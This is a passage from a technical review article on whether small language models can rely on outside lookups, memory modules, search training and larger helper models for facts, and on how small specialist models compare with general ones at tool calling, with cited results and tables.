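More importantly, the proof covers any number of people, but the number of parameters it allows for grows with the square of the number of attributes, so ten times as many attributes could require a hundred times as many parameters. Houliston and colleagues used four attributes in their experiments. The Cornell database has 8.5 million different relations, and the square of that is 72 trillion. The Cornell models used far fewer parameters, because the proof gives only an upper limit and their queries could be phrased loosely, but they also made many mistakes. The theorem therefore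 applies well to a company register, where every entry has the same few fields, but poorly to general knowledge.

In experiments with networks of up to 600,000 parameters, the network size needed to memorise facts rose by about 8 parameters per fact. When networks could look facts up with a tool, the size needed stopped rising at around 1,000 facts. Below that number, the networks with a tool mostly memorised the facts and did badly on new databases. Above it, they learned the general rule for writing a query and could apply it to people who weren't in the training data. To learn to use the tool, a model needs training data varied enough to make memorising harder than learning the tool.

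The researchers also fine-tuned existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, especially for the smaller models. Learning to look the facts up left these scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps, though the researchers sometimes had to stop training early to avoid harming other abilities. This is some of the best evidence for leaving new facts out of a small model. But these facts were added after pretraining, and one test of choosing plausible endings is weak evidence about harder reasoning.

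### An error floor that size cannot lower

Some facts are missing from a model's weights, however large the model is. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) prove in *Position* that such facts set a minimum on a model's error rate. They argue that companies should use small language models mainly to turn requests into structured queries, and leave storage and calculation to ordinary software.

Let *X* be the request, *Z* the relevant information in an outside source, and *Y* the correct answer, which depends on both: Y = h(X, Z). Singh and colleagues assume that *Z* reveals something about *Y* that *X* does not, or in the notation of information theory,

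I(Y; Z | X) > 0.

Then the correct answer to some requests depends on *Z*. A model that receives only *X* can at best give the most likely answer, which will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a clerk asks whether a customer may buy on credit. The customer's standing changes from week to week and is good 80 per cent of the time. A model without access to the accounts does best by always answering yes, and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is its error floor. Now suppose a small model extracts the customer's name and ordinary software checks the accounts. If the small model misreads 5 per cent of requests, the whole system is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

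This guarantee depends on the software applying the right rule, the source returning the right facts, and the small model extracting the request accurately enough. If the model misread 30 per cent of the requests, the proof would no longer show that the lookup system was better.

The proof compares a system that uses the accounts with a model that never consults them. A large general model connected to the same accounts would also avoid the floor. The proof therefore supports connecting a model to a company's records, but not making the model small. The floor also doesn't apply to settled facts that a model can learn in training, such as Napoleon's birth date. The limit in Houliston and colleagues' theorem comes from the space such facts take up, so a larger model can overcome it, but greater size can't make up for information the model never received.

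### Memory attached to the model

A model can use facts stored outside its main network without relying on another company's service. In 2022, Borgeaud and colleagues introduced RETRO, an early design that connected a language model to a large store of raw text and used passages from it to improve the model's predictions. Whoever ran the model could in principle keep the store on their own machines. But raw text takes up a lot of space, and more recent designs store learned parameters instead.

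*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) combines a small "anchor" model, which is always in use, with a much larger bank of parameters for rarer facts. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to make four levels. Each group at the levels they use has its own block of parameters. For a question about the atomic number of hafnium, the software might select a broad science block, then one for chemistry, then one for metals. It adds these blocks to the anchor model's layers before the model answers.

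During training, a block changes only when the model processes documents on the block's topic. This protects rare facts from the overwriting that Huang and colleagues observed in small networks.

The smallest anchor model has 160 million parameters and fetches another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion. With these, its average score on tests of specific knowledge rose from 34.1 to 40.3 per cent, close to the 40.9 of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Some of the improvement came from extra training, but most came from choosing blocks by topic, because the score was only 35.7 when the researchers used a general-purpose block of the same size instead. The effect was greatest for rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17 per cent of the elements that the training text mentioned least, and for 83 per cent with a memory bank.

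The attached memory also did better than simple retrieval. On the specific-knowledge tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 alone, 49.2 with passages from Wikipedia and 52.4 with its memory bank. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, and better retrieval could narrow the gap. The researchers combined the two methods in only one case, with the 410-million-parameter model, and the combination beat either method alone.

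This design saves fast memory and computation, but not total storage. Together, the smallest anchor and its bank have more than ten times as many parameters as the ordinary model they roughly match. That can still be a good trade on a phone, which has much more flash storage than fast memory, because the bank can stay in flash while the phone loads only the blocks it needs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, separates memory at a much finer level. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its Engram module, which looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table. If the text contains "the Big Apple", a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers, and the module reads the lists of learned numbers in those rows. Different phrases sometimes share a row, so the module uses several formulas at once to reduce confusion between them. It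 then compares the retrieved lists with the model's current representation of the text and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. If the phrase appears in a sentence about fruit, that number should be close to 0, so the association with New York has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model to devote to this table. A mixture-of-experts model leaves some of its parameters idle at each step. They moved some of these idle parameters from the experts to the table, keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. The model did best when they moved 20 to 25 per cent of the idle parameters. Moving too many made it worse, because a table of phrases can't replace the experts.

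The 27-billion-parameter model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, than a model of the same size without it. It also scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, and 2.4 points higher on competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several of its early layers to work out what a familiar name or phrase refers to, while a table does this in one step and leaves more layers free for reasoning.

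This is encouraging for Karpathy's idea that a model uses resources for memory that it could use for thinking. But Engram moves memory into a table that takes less compute to use, without reducing how much is stored, and the model with the table had more knowledge than the one without. Its factual knowledge seems to depend heavily on the table. With the module switched off, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests, according to Introl's *DeepSeek's Engram Separates Memory from Reasoning in LLM Architecture Breakthrough*.

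The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. The table can therefore sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce, fast memory of its graphics processors. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, moving a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3 per cent. A released model, DeepSeek V4.1, now uses this design. When LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, moved that model's tables to ordinary memory, the graphics processors had room for 36 per cent more of the working data that a model keeps about its context, and speed was about the same.

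| Design | What the memory contains | How to change one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell lookup model | Short records | Edit or delete the record |
| RETRO | Raw text | Edit the text |
| Apple's memory bank | Parameters grouped by topic | Retrain a block, which also holds many other facts |
| DeepSeek's Engram | Parameters grouped by short phrase | Retrain the table rows, which other phrases may share |

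With Apple's and DeepSeek's designs, a user or company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need an outside service to supply general facts. The same is true of the Cornell model if its database is also stored locally. The software that matches queries to records represents each record as 384 numbers. At two bytes per number, 54.6 million records would take up about 42 gigabytes, compared with less than one for the model itself.

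Facts that change are harder to handle. A memory bank that nobody has updated since training has the same error floor as ordinary weights. Apple's researchers can train new blocks on new documents, including a company's private ones, but training is too slow to keep up with a customer's credit standing or yesterday's orders. The Cornell database can take a new record at any time, as long as someone supplies it.

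## Can a small model find and use what it does not know?

The Cornell models send queries in a fixed form to a database built for them, but a cognitive core would have to get many of its facts from search engines, documents and larger models that were not designed for it.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a lookup. A model with 4 billion parameters was calculating the torque, or turning force, that drag exerts on an antenna made of three cylinders. Its first result was implausibly small. It queried a larger model for the correct drag formula for a cylinder lying across the flow, and for whether the cylinder's length mattered. According to the larger model's response, drag depends on the area facing the flow, which is diameter times length. The small model had used the area of the cylinder's circular end. It corrected this and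 reached the right torque.

The model needed some physics of its own to do this. It had to know roughly how large the torque should be to notice that something was wrong. It needed the concept of drag, and some of the vocabulary, to ask a useful question. To pick the answer out of the reply, it had to recognise which quantity in its calculation the reply was about. It also had to know how to combine the drag on three sections into one torque to use the formula. In general, a lookup supplies only the missing fact, and the model has to notice the gap, ask a good question, pick out the answer and reason with it using what it already knows.

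### Picking out the answer

The easiest skill to test is picking out an answer, because researchers can supply the right text and skip the search. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested five general models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Half were questions people had typed into Google, and half came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

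Pandey first asked each model the questions without any text, to see which answers it already knew, and then repeated them with passages from a sample of Wikipedia. In one version an ordinary search method chose the passages, and in the other the first passage always contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three of the models on the 756 questions whose answers appeared in the sample.

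| Questions and passages | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, ordinary search | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Answer unknown, passage contains it | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Answer known, ordinary search | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Answer known, passage contains it | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even with the answer in front of it, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6 per cent of the questions it had not been able to answer alone. The passages also spoiled many answers it had known. Pandey combined the two effects for ordinary search. The model did not know 81.5 per cent of the answers and gained 8.0 points on those questions. It knew the other 18.5 per cent and lost 51.2 points on them:

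0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0

So searching made the model slightly less accurate overall. With passages that contained the answer, it gained 4.2 points by the same calculation (0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6).

The loss of 3 points is weak evidence about search in general, because Pandey's search was poor. The sample covered about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, and the best search method put the answer in its top five passages for fewer than a quarter of the questions. The models were mostly reading irrelevant text, but their inability to ignore it is still a weakness. Even when Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model that it could rely on its own knowledge if the passages didn't help, it scored 12.5 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent without passages.

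The figure of 14.6 per cent is also too low, because Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. One model, asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, replied that construction took place between 1887 and 1889, and this was marked wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the score to about 21 per cent. The same rule may exaggerate the damage to known answers, since a model that gave a one-word answer without a passage might give a full sentence when it had one to cite.

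A passage that contained the answer did not always contain the evidence for it. Pandey searched for passages with the right words, and a passage can mention an answer such as "France" without having anything to do with the question. This matters most for HotpotQA, where a 100-word passage may hold only part of what the model needs. However, leaving out the 15 per cent of passages that seemed least relevant hardly changed the results.

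Pandey also rounded the parameters of four of the models to 4 bits, which may have made them worse at reading. The fifth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ran at 16 bits and also did worse with search than without. But Pandey tested it only with ordinary search, so the results don't show whether a 16-bit model can use a good passage.

Some of the failures were too plain for these objections to explain. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the 3-billion-parameter model answered with the name of the film's star, Liam Neeson, which it took from the passage. When the 7-billion-parameter model failed despite having a passage that contained the answer, it wrote something unrelated to the passage in 61 per cent of cases and declined to answer in another 24 per cent. The most likely remedy is training, since none of these models had been specially trained to use retrieved text. *Models for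 minimalist RAG* (2026), one of several works to make this point, cites compact models built for retrieval that compete with general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA.

Better evidence also helps. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model the evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model had found when it correctly answered 926 questions by searching. The small model's accuracy rose from 47.9 to 74.7 per cent. Some of this rise may come from the choice of questions, because 47.9 is also the score that a 1.7-billion-parameter model got on an ordinary set. Another language model had also condensed the documents, which made them easier to read. Still, a model far smaller than Pandey's largest could use good evidence most of the time.

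The layout of the text they are given seems to matter more for small models than for large ones. Cogotti (2026), in *Noësis*, describes a commercial system for questions about television audiences. When software worked out the peak figures in advance and put them at the top of the text, a 2-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter model both reported them correctly every time. When the right passage about a moment in a broadcast was mixed in with other search results, the small model usually answered from the wrong part of the file, while the large one always found the right part. These were small tests by a company seeking a patent on the system.

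### Learning to search

Menlo Research trained Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find facts instead of storing them. Dao and Vu (2025, *Jan-nano Technical Report*) started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and trained it using only reinforcement learning on 10,325 questions, each requiring two to four linked facts. A local program imitated a search engine, with one tool that returned up to ten results with short previews and another that fetched a document's full text.

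At first, the model earned rewards for correct answers, for tool calls that worked and for following the required format. Dao and Vu then dropped the reward for tool calls, so the model had to search in whatever way led to correct answers. Finally, they increased the length of text the model could handle from 8,000 to 40,000 tokens.

With Google search and a tool for reading web pages, Jan-nano scored 80.7 per cent on SimpleQA, and a variant that could read longer texts scored 83.2. Qwen3-4B, the model Jan-nano was trained from, scored 59.2 with the same tools. The extra training added more than 20 points without a larger model or a better search engine.

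Dao and Vu's table makes Jan-nano look better than it is by listing these scores beside those of large models tested closed-book, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.9 per cent. A model that can search should beat one that can't on a test of obscure facts. The only large model with tools, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, scored 78.2 per cent. Dao and Vu warn that differences in the tools may have affected this comparison, so Jan-nano's small lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. But the result suggests that a trained small model can match a much larger one at looking up single facts.

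SimpleQA's questions usually name the person or thing they are about, which makes it easy to write a good search query. In an earlier experiment on a tenth of the test, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 62.2 per cent, while one with 4 billion scored 71.0 per cent. In the examples Dao and Vu give, the larger model added date filters that removed the right pages, then made up an answer. Jan-nano sometimes finds the right document but misreads it, which they attribute to its small size.

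BrowseComp is a harder test, with questions whose answers are difficult to find on the web. Early in 2026, *RE-TRAC* (2026) reported a score of 30.0 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter search model, and *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) reported 31.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 74.4 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters.

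They did it by writing training questions that are hard to answer by a shortcut. Their software starts from an obscure subject and gathers clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. It leaves out names and makes exact values vaguer, so "1863" becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search model then tries each question, and the software revises any that the model solves too quickly. The small model learned from 40,000 successful searches by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

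| Model | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before this training | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | 74.4 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its teacher | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.2 | 78.3 |

Much of the progress since early 2026 came from a better starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, which already scored 53.2. The small searcher is much closer to its teacher on BrowseComp than on WideSearch, which asks for many answers arranged in a table. One reason may be that a model that ran out of turns could clear its context and start again up to five times on BrowseComp, but not on WideSearch.

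A small model can search fairly well without specialising in it. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 69.9 on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for assistants with tools. The search model in *RE-TRAC* scored 70.4.

One shortcut that Deng and colleagues try to remove shows why broad knowledge helps a model search. A question described a coastal town linked to a Roman conqueror, who later crossed a boundary river and set off wars that ended in the death of a queen. Before searching, the model suggested Cleopatra, and later put that name in a query. Guessing like this spoils a training question but is useful in ordinary work. A model that knows some Roman history can guess the answer and check it, whereas one that doesn't has to identify the town first.

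### Knowing when to search

A model also has to recognise that it needs to search. Small models store less knowledge than large ones, but Liu and colleagues found that they also searched less. An untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model searched 1.72 times per HotpotQA question, while a 32-billion-parameter model searched about three times. The small model often made up an answer instead, or wrote a tool call in the wrong format.

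Distillation from the large model hardly helped, because the small model learned to skip searches for facts that only the large model had memorized. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only training examples in which the large model looked everything up, and threw out any with phrases such as "I remember". The small model's score on HotpotQA, which measures how far its answers overlap with the correct ones, rose to 57.6, from 47.9 after ordinary distillation. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.3. But on a version of BrowseComp, the small model scored only 10.0, no better than after ordinary distillation and less than half the large model's 21.0.

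The researchers then let the models answer from memory the search queries on which they were most confident. Doing this for 5 per cent of queries lowered the large model's score by 0.3 points, and the scores of two versions of the small model by 4.8 and 9.0 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search. The test was somewhat unfair, because the small models had just learned not to answer from memory. An early mistake can also ruin the answer to a question that takes several searches, so even a few wrong guesses can lower the score considerably.

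Hovagimian (2026) also doesn't trust small models to judge what they know, and designed Evolve to look up every factual question, even when the model might know the answer. On 250 questions from MMLU, Evolve's 2-billion-parameter model confidently gave a wrong answer 28 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about open questions, because MMLU is multiple-choice and gives a model little opportunity to express doubt.

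The small model first decides whether a question is factual, and if so writes a search text for each relevant subject. Software compares each text with a store of short encyclopedia-style articles. If no article is similar enough, a large model writes a new one, which is stored for later questions with an expiry date. The small model then writes its answer from the articles.

Hovagimian had to give the small model detailed rules for writing search queries. The model must remove the question's wording, any answer choices and any specific numbers, and keep only a phrase that could be a heading in a textbook's index. For a question about protein folding, it might search for "thermodynamics of protein folding" in physics and "protein folding mechanisms and stability" in biology. The model must therefore already know which subjects a question belongs to and which terms their textbooks use.

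On three sets of 250 questions, Evolve raised the small model's scores from between 20 and 33 per cent to between 60 and 84 per cent. The large model contributed much of this, since it wrote more than one new article per question on the first run. Hovagimian doesn't report how well the large model would have done alone, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost by passing its knowledge through a small one. On a second run, calls to the large model fell by 57 per cent on the set that Hovagimian wrote, and by 31 and 24 per cent on the other two. But that run repeated the same questions, and calls would fall by less on new ones.

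Even when it had the right article, the small model made 36 mistakes in the first run on Hovagimian's own questions. In one, it wrote that the United States had given the Statue of Liberty to France. Looking everything up can also lower accuracy where the model's own knowledge is sufficient. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 70.4 to 66.8 per cent when the model could use only the articles, and to 68.4 per cent when it could also use its own knowledge.

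Somewhat larger models seem to have a useful sense of what they don't know. *Search2Skill* (2026) examined four Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. But even large commercial models are far from reliable at this. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) asked several of them about news that appeared after their training. Without a search tool, they declined to answer only 43 to 77 per cent of these questions. Some of their caution was a reaction to the questions' wording, so it may not show that they knew what they didn't know.

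Training can improve this judgement in small models too. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to search selectively, and compared them with models trained by an earlier method, which searched far more often. On three sets of search questions, the selective 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 points higher than its counterpart, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 points higher. Always searching is therefore a sensible rule for a small model without this training, but a small model with it can probably do better.

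### Buying a single missing fact

A model may not detect that it lacks a fact until it is halfway through a problem. Lee and colleagues studied this in eight models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They stopped the models partway through failed solutions, at points from which eight further attempts all failed. Prompting the model to double-check its work at these points helped only a little. A relevant hint from a larger model helped much more, and a hint about a different problem had almost no effect.

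A model that fails in this way may still have the fact in its weights. When the researchers took 64 attempts instead of eight, more than a third of these points led to at least one correct answer. Calderon and colleagues similarly found with factual questions that a model may have stored something it can rarely recall. A hint helps whether the fact is missing or only hard to recall.

Small models often wrote words that signal doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", but the reasoning that followed led to a correct answer less often than it did in larger models. They also gained less from the same kind of hint. Lee and colleagues concluded that small models have to learn both to request help and to use it.

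FLyBy-4B, a model built from Qwen3-4B, was trained to ask larger models short questions while it reasons. It can choose among three DeepSeek models, and the stronger ones cost more. The larger model never receives the original problem, and software rejects any question that copies too much of it, so the small model can't pass the whole problem on.

The first training examples came from failed solutions that a single question could rescue. From the same point, all four attempts without help had to fail and at least three of four with help had to succeed. Only 95 solutions out of 800 problems met this standard. Reinforcement learning then taught the model when a question was worth its price. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

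reward = 1 − 0.1 × C,

where C is the cost of the attempt on a scale from 0, for the cheapest attempt at that problem, to 1, for the most expensive. The cheapest correct solution therefore earned 1 and the most expensive 0.9. Because a wrong answer always earned nothing, the model could not profit by failing cheaply.

Lee and colleagues tested it on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B had usually failed, in mathematics, science, medicine and other subjects. They measured how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of eight attempts was.

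| Model | One attempt | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to search Wikipedia | 7.2% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, asking one question before it reasons | 14.0% | 34.1% |
| FLyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% |
| FLyBy-8B | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6% | 56.9% |

FLyBy-4B beats the much larger Qwen3-14B when each model gets eight attempts, at well under half the cost. This advantage is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right, as when automatic tests can check a program. Qwen3-14B is still better on average when a medical question allows only one attempt.

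The table also shows that reasoning before asking helps. A model that asks at the start has to guess what it will need, while FLyBy can wait until it gets stuck. Lee and colleagues checked this by stopping FLyBy-4B at the points where it chose to ask. Asking raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while thinking longer instead brought almost no improvement.

Most of the benefit came from what FLyBy did with the larger models' replies. The larger models did not see the problems, but their replies could still have given away the answers. To test for this, the researchers gave the replies to the original Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, and its accuracy rose by only 2 points. In one medical problem, the reply explained that leakage around an artificial heart valve can destroy red blood cells. FLyBy still had to connect this with the patient's new heart murmur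 and choose the right scan.

Lee and colleagues describe FLyBy as a cognitive core, and it is one of the closest things yet to Karpathy's idea. It gets the knowledge it lacks from much larger models, which store that knowledge in their weights and which someone else has to run. Those models can give wrong answers, and each query may reveal private information. Small models with access to the same outside knowledge can also perform differently. FLyBy-8B and FLyBy-4B could query the same DeepSeek models, but FLyBy-8B solved about a third more problems on a single attempt.

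## On which bounded tasks do small specialists match general models?

FLyBy-4B has to handle any problem it is given, from drag on an antenna to a leaking heart valve. Many companies only need a model that turns "remind me to call the dentist at nine" into a calendar entry, or that finds one figure in a set of accounts. These tasks are bounded, so a developer can train a small model on the kinds of request it will receive and the tools it will use. Several developers report that such a model beats general models many times its size, but their results depend heavily on which general models they chose and how they ran the tests.

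### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a company trains a small model to turn requests such as "pay Harlow Fasteners for March" into calls to its accounting software, then compares it with a general model. Both models should have the same tools. Otherwise the comparison may mostly measure the effect of the different tools, as when Jan-nano's developers listed its scores with a search engine beside those of large models without one.

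Both models should also get similar preparation. If the small model was trained on 5,000 payment requests and the general model gets one line of instructions, the small model may score higher because of that training. The company may not be able to retrain the general model, but it can describe the tools fully and try several sets of instructions.

The test should compare the specialist with a general model that the company could use today, and it should include suppliers or tools that were not in either model's training data. It should also weight errors by their consequences. Asking which March invoice to pay wastes ten seconds, while paying the wrong supplier may lose the money, but a plain accuracy score can count each as one failure.

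None of the published comparisons below meets all of these conditions.

### Choosing one function and filling it in

In the narrowest of these tasks, the model receives a request and a list of functions, picks a function and fills in its arguments. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues make the most dramatic claim for specialists. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, in one pass over 187,542 examples from ToolBench. ToolBench is a collection of requests and solutions that involve more than 16,000 real APIs. The fine-tuned model passed 77.6 per cent of 1,100 test requests, some of which needed several tools. ChatGPT passed 26.0 per cent and Claude 2.7 per cent.

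This is weak evidence about today's general models. Jhandi and colleagues don't say which versions of ChatGPT and Claude they used, but other details suggest the models were from 2023. They also compared their model with ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it on ToolBench. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was at most 30.2 per cent. Since both models were specialists, specialised training can't explain why the one that was 20 times smaller did so much better.

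The scoring may explain some of the small model's lead over ChatGPT. ChatGPT judged the solutions and nobody ran the calls, so a call in the right format could pass even if a live service would have rejected it. The small model's scores also hardly changed with difficulty. It passed 78.5 per cent of the requests that needed one tool it had seen in training, and 80.0 per cent of the hardest group, which needed several tools. ChatGPT's pass rate fell from 33 to 5 per cent between these groups. A judge that rewarded the ToolBench format would produce this pattern. Jhandi and colleagues warn that their model was closely fitted to the test and may not work as well with other tools.

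Google makes a more modest claim for FunctionGemma, a model with 270 million parameters. It trained the model for function calling in general and expects users to train it further on particular functions. Google's *FunctionGemma* reports a test on phone commands, such as adding a contact or turning on the flashlight. Further training raised accuracy from 58 to 85 per cent on commands that were not in the training data. Google gives no score for a larger model on the same commands, so the test shows that further training helps but not whether the specialist matches a general model. At 85 per cent accuracy, about one command in seven still fails, which most people would tolerate when turning on a flashlight but not when making a payment.

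Without that further training, FunctionGemma performs poorly on complicated requests. Its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, reports results on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of tests. The model scored 61.6 per cent on simple calls, but only 20.8 per cent on requests from real users that needed several calls chosen from several functions.

The smallest model of this kind is Needle, a 26-million-parameter model from the start-up Cactus. Its co-creator Ndubuaku argues in *Needle* that calling a tool doesn't require reasoning. The model matches the request to a tool's name, copies the argument values from the request and writes them in the required format. Cactus therefore left out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters in an ordinary language model and which many researchers think are important for recalling facts.

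Ndubuaku's description fits a request such as "What's the weather in San Francisco?", because the tool is called `get_weather` and the city is in the request. The description doesn't fit the factory owner's question about the oldest supplier, because that question contains no word for the field to sort by or the sort order. The model card, Cactus' *Needle*, gives the model's speed and training but no accuracy figures, so it's unclear how often Needle succeeds even on the easier kind of request.

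According to the card, Cactus pretrained Needle on 200 billion tokens, then trained it on 2 billion tokens of function calls distilled from Google's Gemini 3.1. FunctionGemma's training used 6 trillion tokens. Both models are small and specialized, but their training data was extensive and broad.

Small general models have also become much better at calling functions, so a company choosing a specialist should compare it with these as well as with the largest models. XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B* reports that this 4-billion-parameter general model scored 65.1 on a recent version of the Berkeley tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.1 and Google's Gemma4-12B only 37.4. Because general models of similar size differ this much, a specialist can look very good or quite ordinary depending on which one its developer compares it with.

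### Looking things up in one field

A harder kind of task requires several calls to the same few tools to find one answer. *Building FinQA* (2026), from Snorkel AI, a company that makes training data and benchmarks, describes one such test. The test has 290 questions about the annual reports of 22 American companies. To answer one about the ratio of Alphabet's domestic to foreign income in 2022, the model first lists the tables available for Alphabet, then looks at the columns of the most promising one. It writes a database query for the two figures, divides one by the other and submits the answer. The software rejects queries for a whole table, so the model has to work out exactly which data to request.

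Snorkel and researchers at Berkeley used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for this job. The training data consisted of 5,110 questions and answers about 207 companies, according to rLLM, the Berkeley project behind the training software. The table compares the resulting specialist, rLLM-FinQA-4B, with general models, using scores from Snorkel AI and its archived leaderboard, *SnorkelFinance*.

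| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 |
| rLLM-FinQA-4B | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.4 |
| Mistral Large | 13.4 |

The specialist beat a general model from its own family that is almost 60 times larger. Both models had the same tools, but the 235-billion-parameter model wasn't given the same reinforcement learning, so training seems to have made up for a great deal of size. The specialist was still more than 20 points behind the best general models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI had released six months before Snorkel announced the result.

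How the small model learned is more encouraging than its rank. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) compares three training plans. The model scored 66.3 per cent on an internal test after training on questions about a single table, 61.6 when questions about several tables were added, and 64.8 when it moved from single to multiple tables in stages. It seems to have learned general habits from the simple questions, such as looking at a table before querying it and trying again after an error. A training run cost less than $500.

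Those habits may be less useful when the question is vague. Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning* describes a harder test, with questions such as how significant AT&T's obligations to its retired workers are and what they indicate about how it manages long-term debt. Each question takes about 12 steps to answer on average. Qwen3 235B scored 17.7 per cent, down from 51.4 on the easier test, and the best model on the leaderboard scored 53.1. The leaderboard has no entry for the 4-billion-parameter specialist, so it doesn't show whether the specialist keeps its advantage when it has to decide what to look for.

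VectraYX-Nano is a much smaller specialist, with 42 million parameters, for a field where facts change daily. It answers questions in Spanish about computer security, such as whether criminals are already exploiting a newly discovered flaw. Santillana (2026) designed it from the start to get such facts from six outside services. In *VectraYX-Nano*, Santillana argues that a small model can be more useful than a large one if it calls a tool when it needs one and the large one makes up an answer.

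Designing a model around tools evidently doesn't ensure that it can use them, since VectraYX-Nano has so far seldom chosen the right one. It scored 0.230 out of 1 on a test of tool choice, and only after Santillana had greatly increased the share of tool calls in its final training. With fewer examples it scored zero. Doubling the recommended amount of pretraining lowered scores, and most of the models trained that way also scored zero. A version with 260 million parameters averaged 0.445, though its score varied widely between training runs. Santillana concludes that the main obstacle is the training mixture rather than the model's size, and says that the model isn't meant to compete with large ones.

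### Where small models fall behind

The tasks so far end with one answer, but in many jobs each action changes something that later actions depend on. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (Liparulo and Pierri, 2026) tested this with software for designing electronic components. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) An engineer might ask a model to create a component, add two ports and wire them together. The model has to make the calls in that order, because it can't connect a port that doesn't exist. Manufacturers often want to run such a model on their own machines, since the names of parts can reveal unreleased products.

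Liparulo and Pierri built a copy of the design software with 14 tools and gave seven open models several groups of tasks. The simplest tasks needed one tool call, and the longer ones needed three to five, with every name supplied. Another group referred back to earlier tasks without repeating the names. The hardest group combined all these difficulties in one session. After creating two similar components, the model might have to "create sub3 like the others and wire it the same way". Liparulo and Pierri scored each model by the share of the expected calls it made correctly.

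Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a small model meant for phones and laptops, scored within 14 per cent of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on five of the six groups of tasks. On the hardest group it scored 0.517 and the larger model 0.972. Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B began to fail sooner, averaging 0.753 on the self-contained tasks but 0.139 on the two groups that required it to remember earlier tasks. Llama has 8 billion parameters, while Gemma 4 E4B's name suggests 4 billion, so the point at which a small model fails depends on its training as well as its size.

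In practice the gap would probably be wider. After each task, Liparulo and Pierri undid the model's changes and put the design into the state it should have been in, so one mistake couldn't spoil the next task. A real design session has no such correction. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, the calls are independent and the model can't repair its mistakes, the chance of completing *n* calls is

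P = pⁿ.

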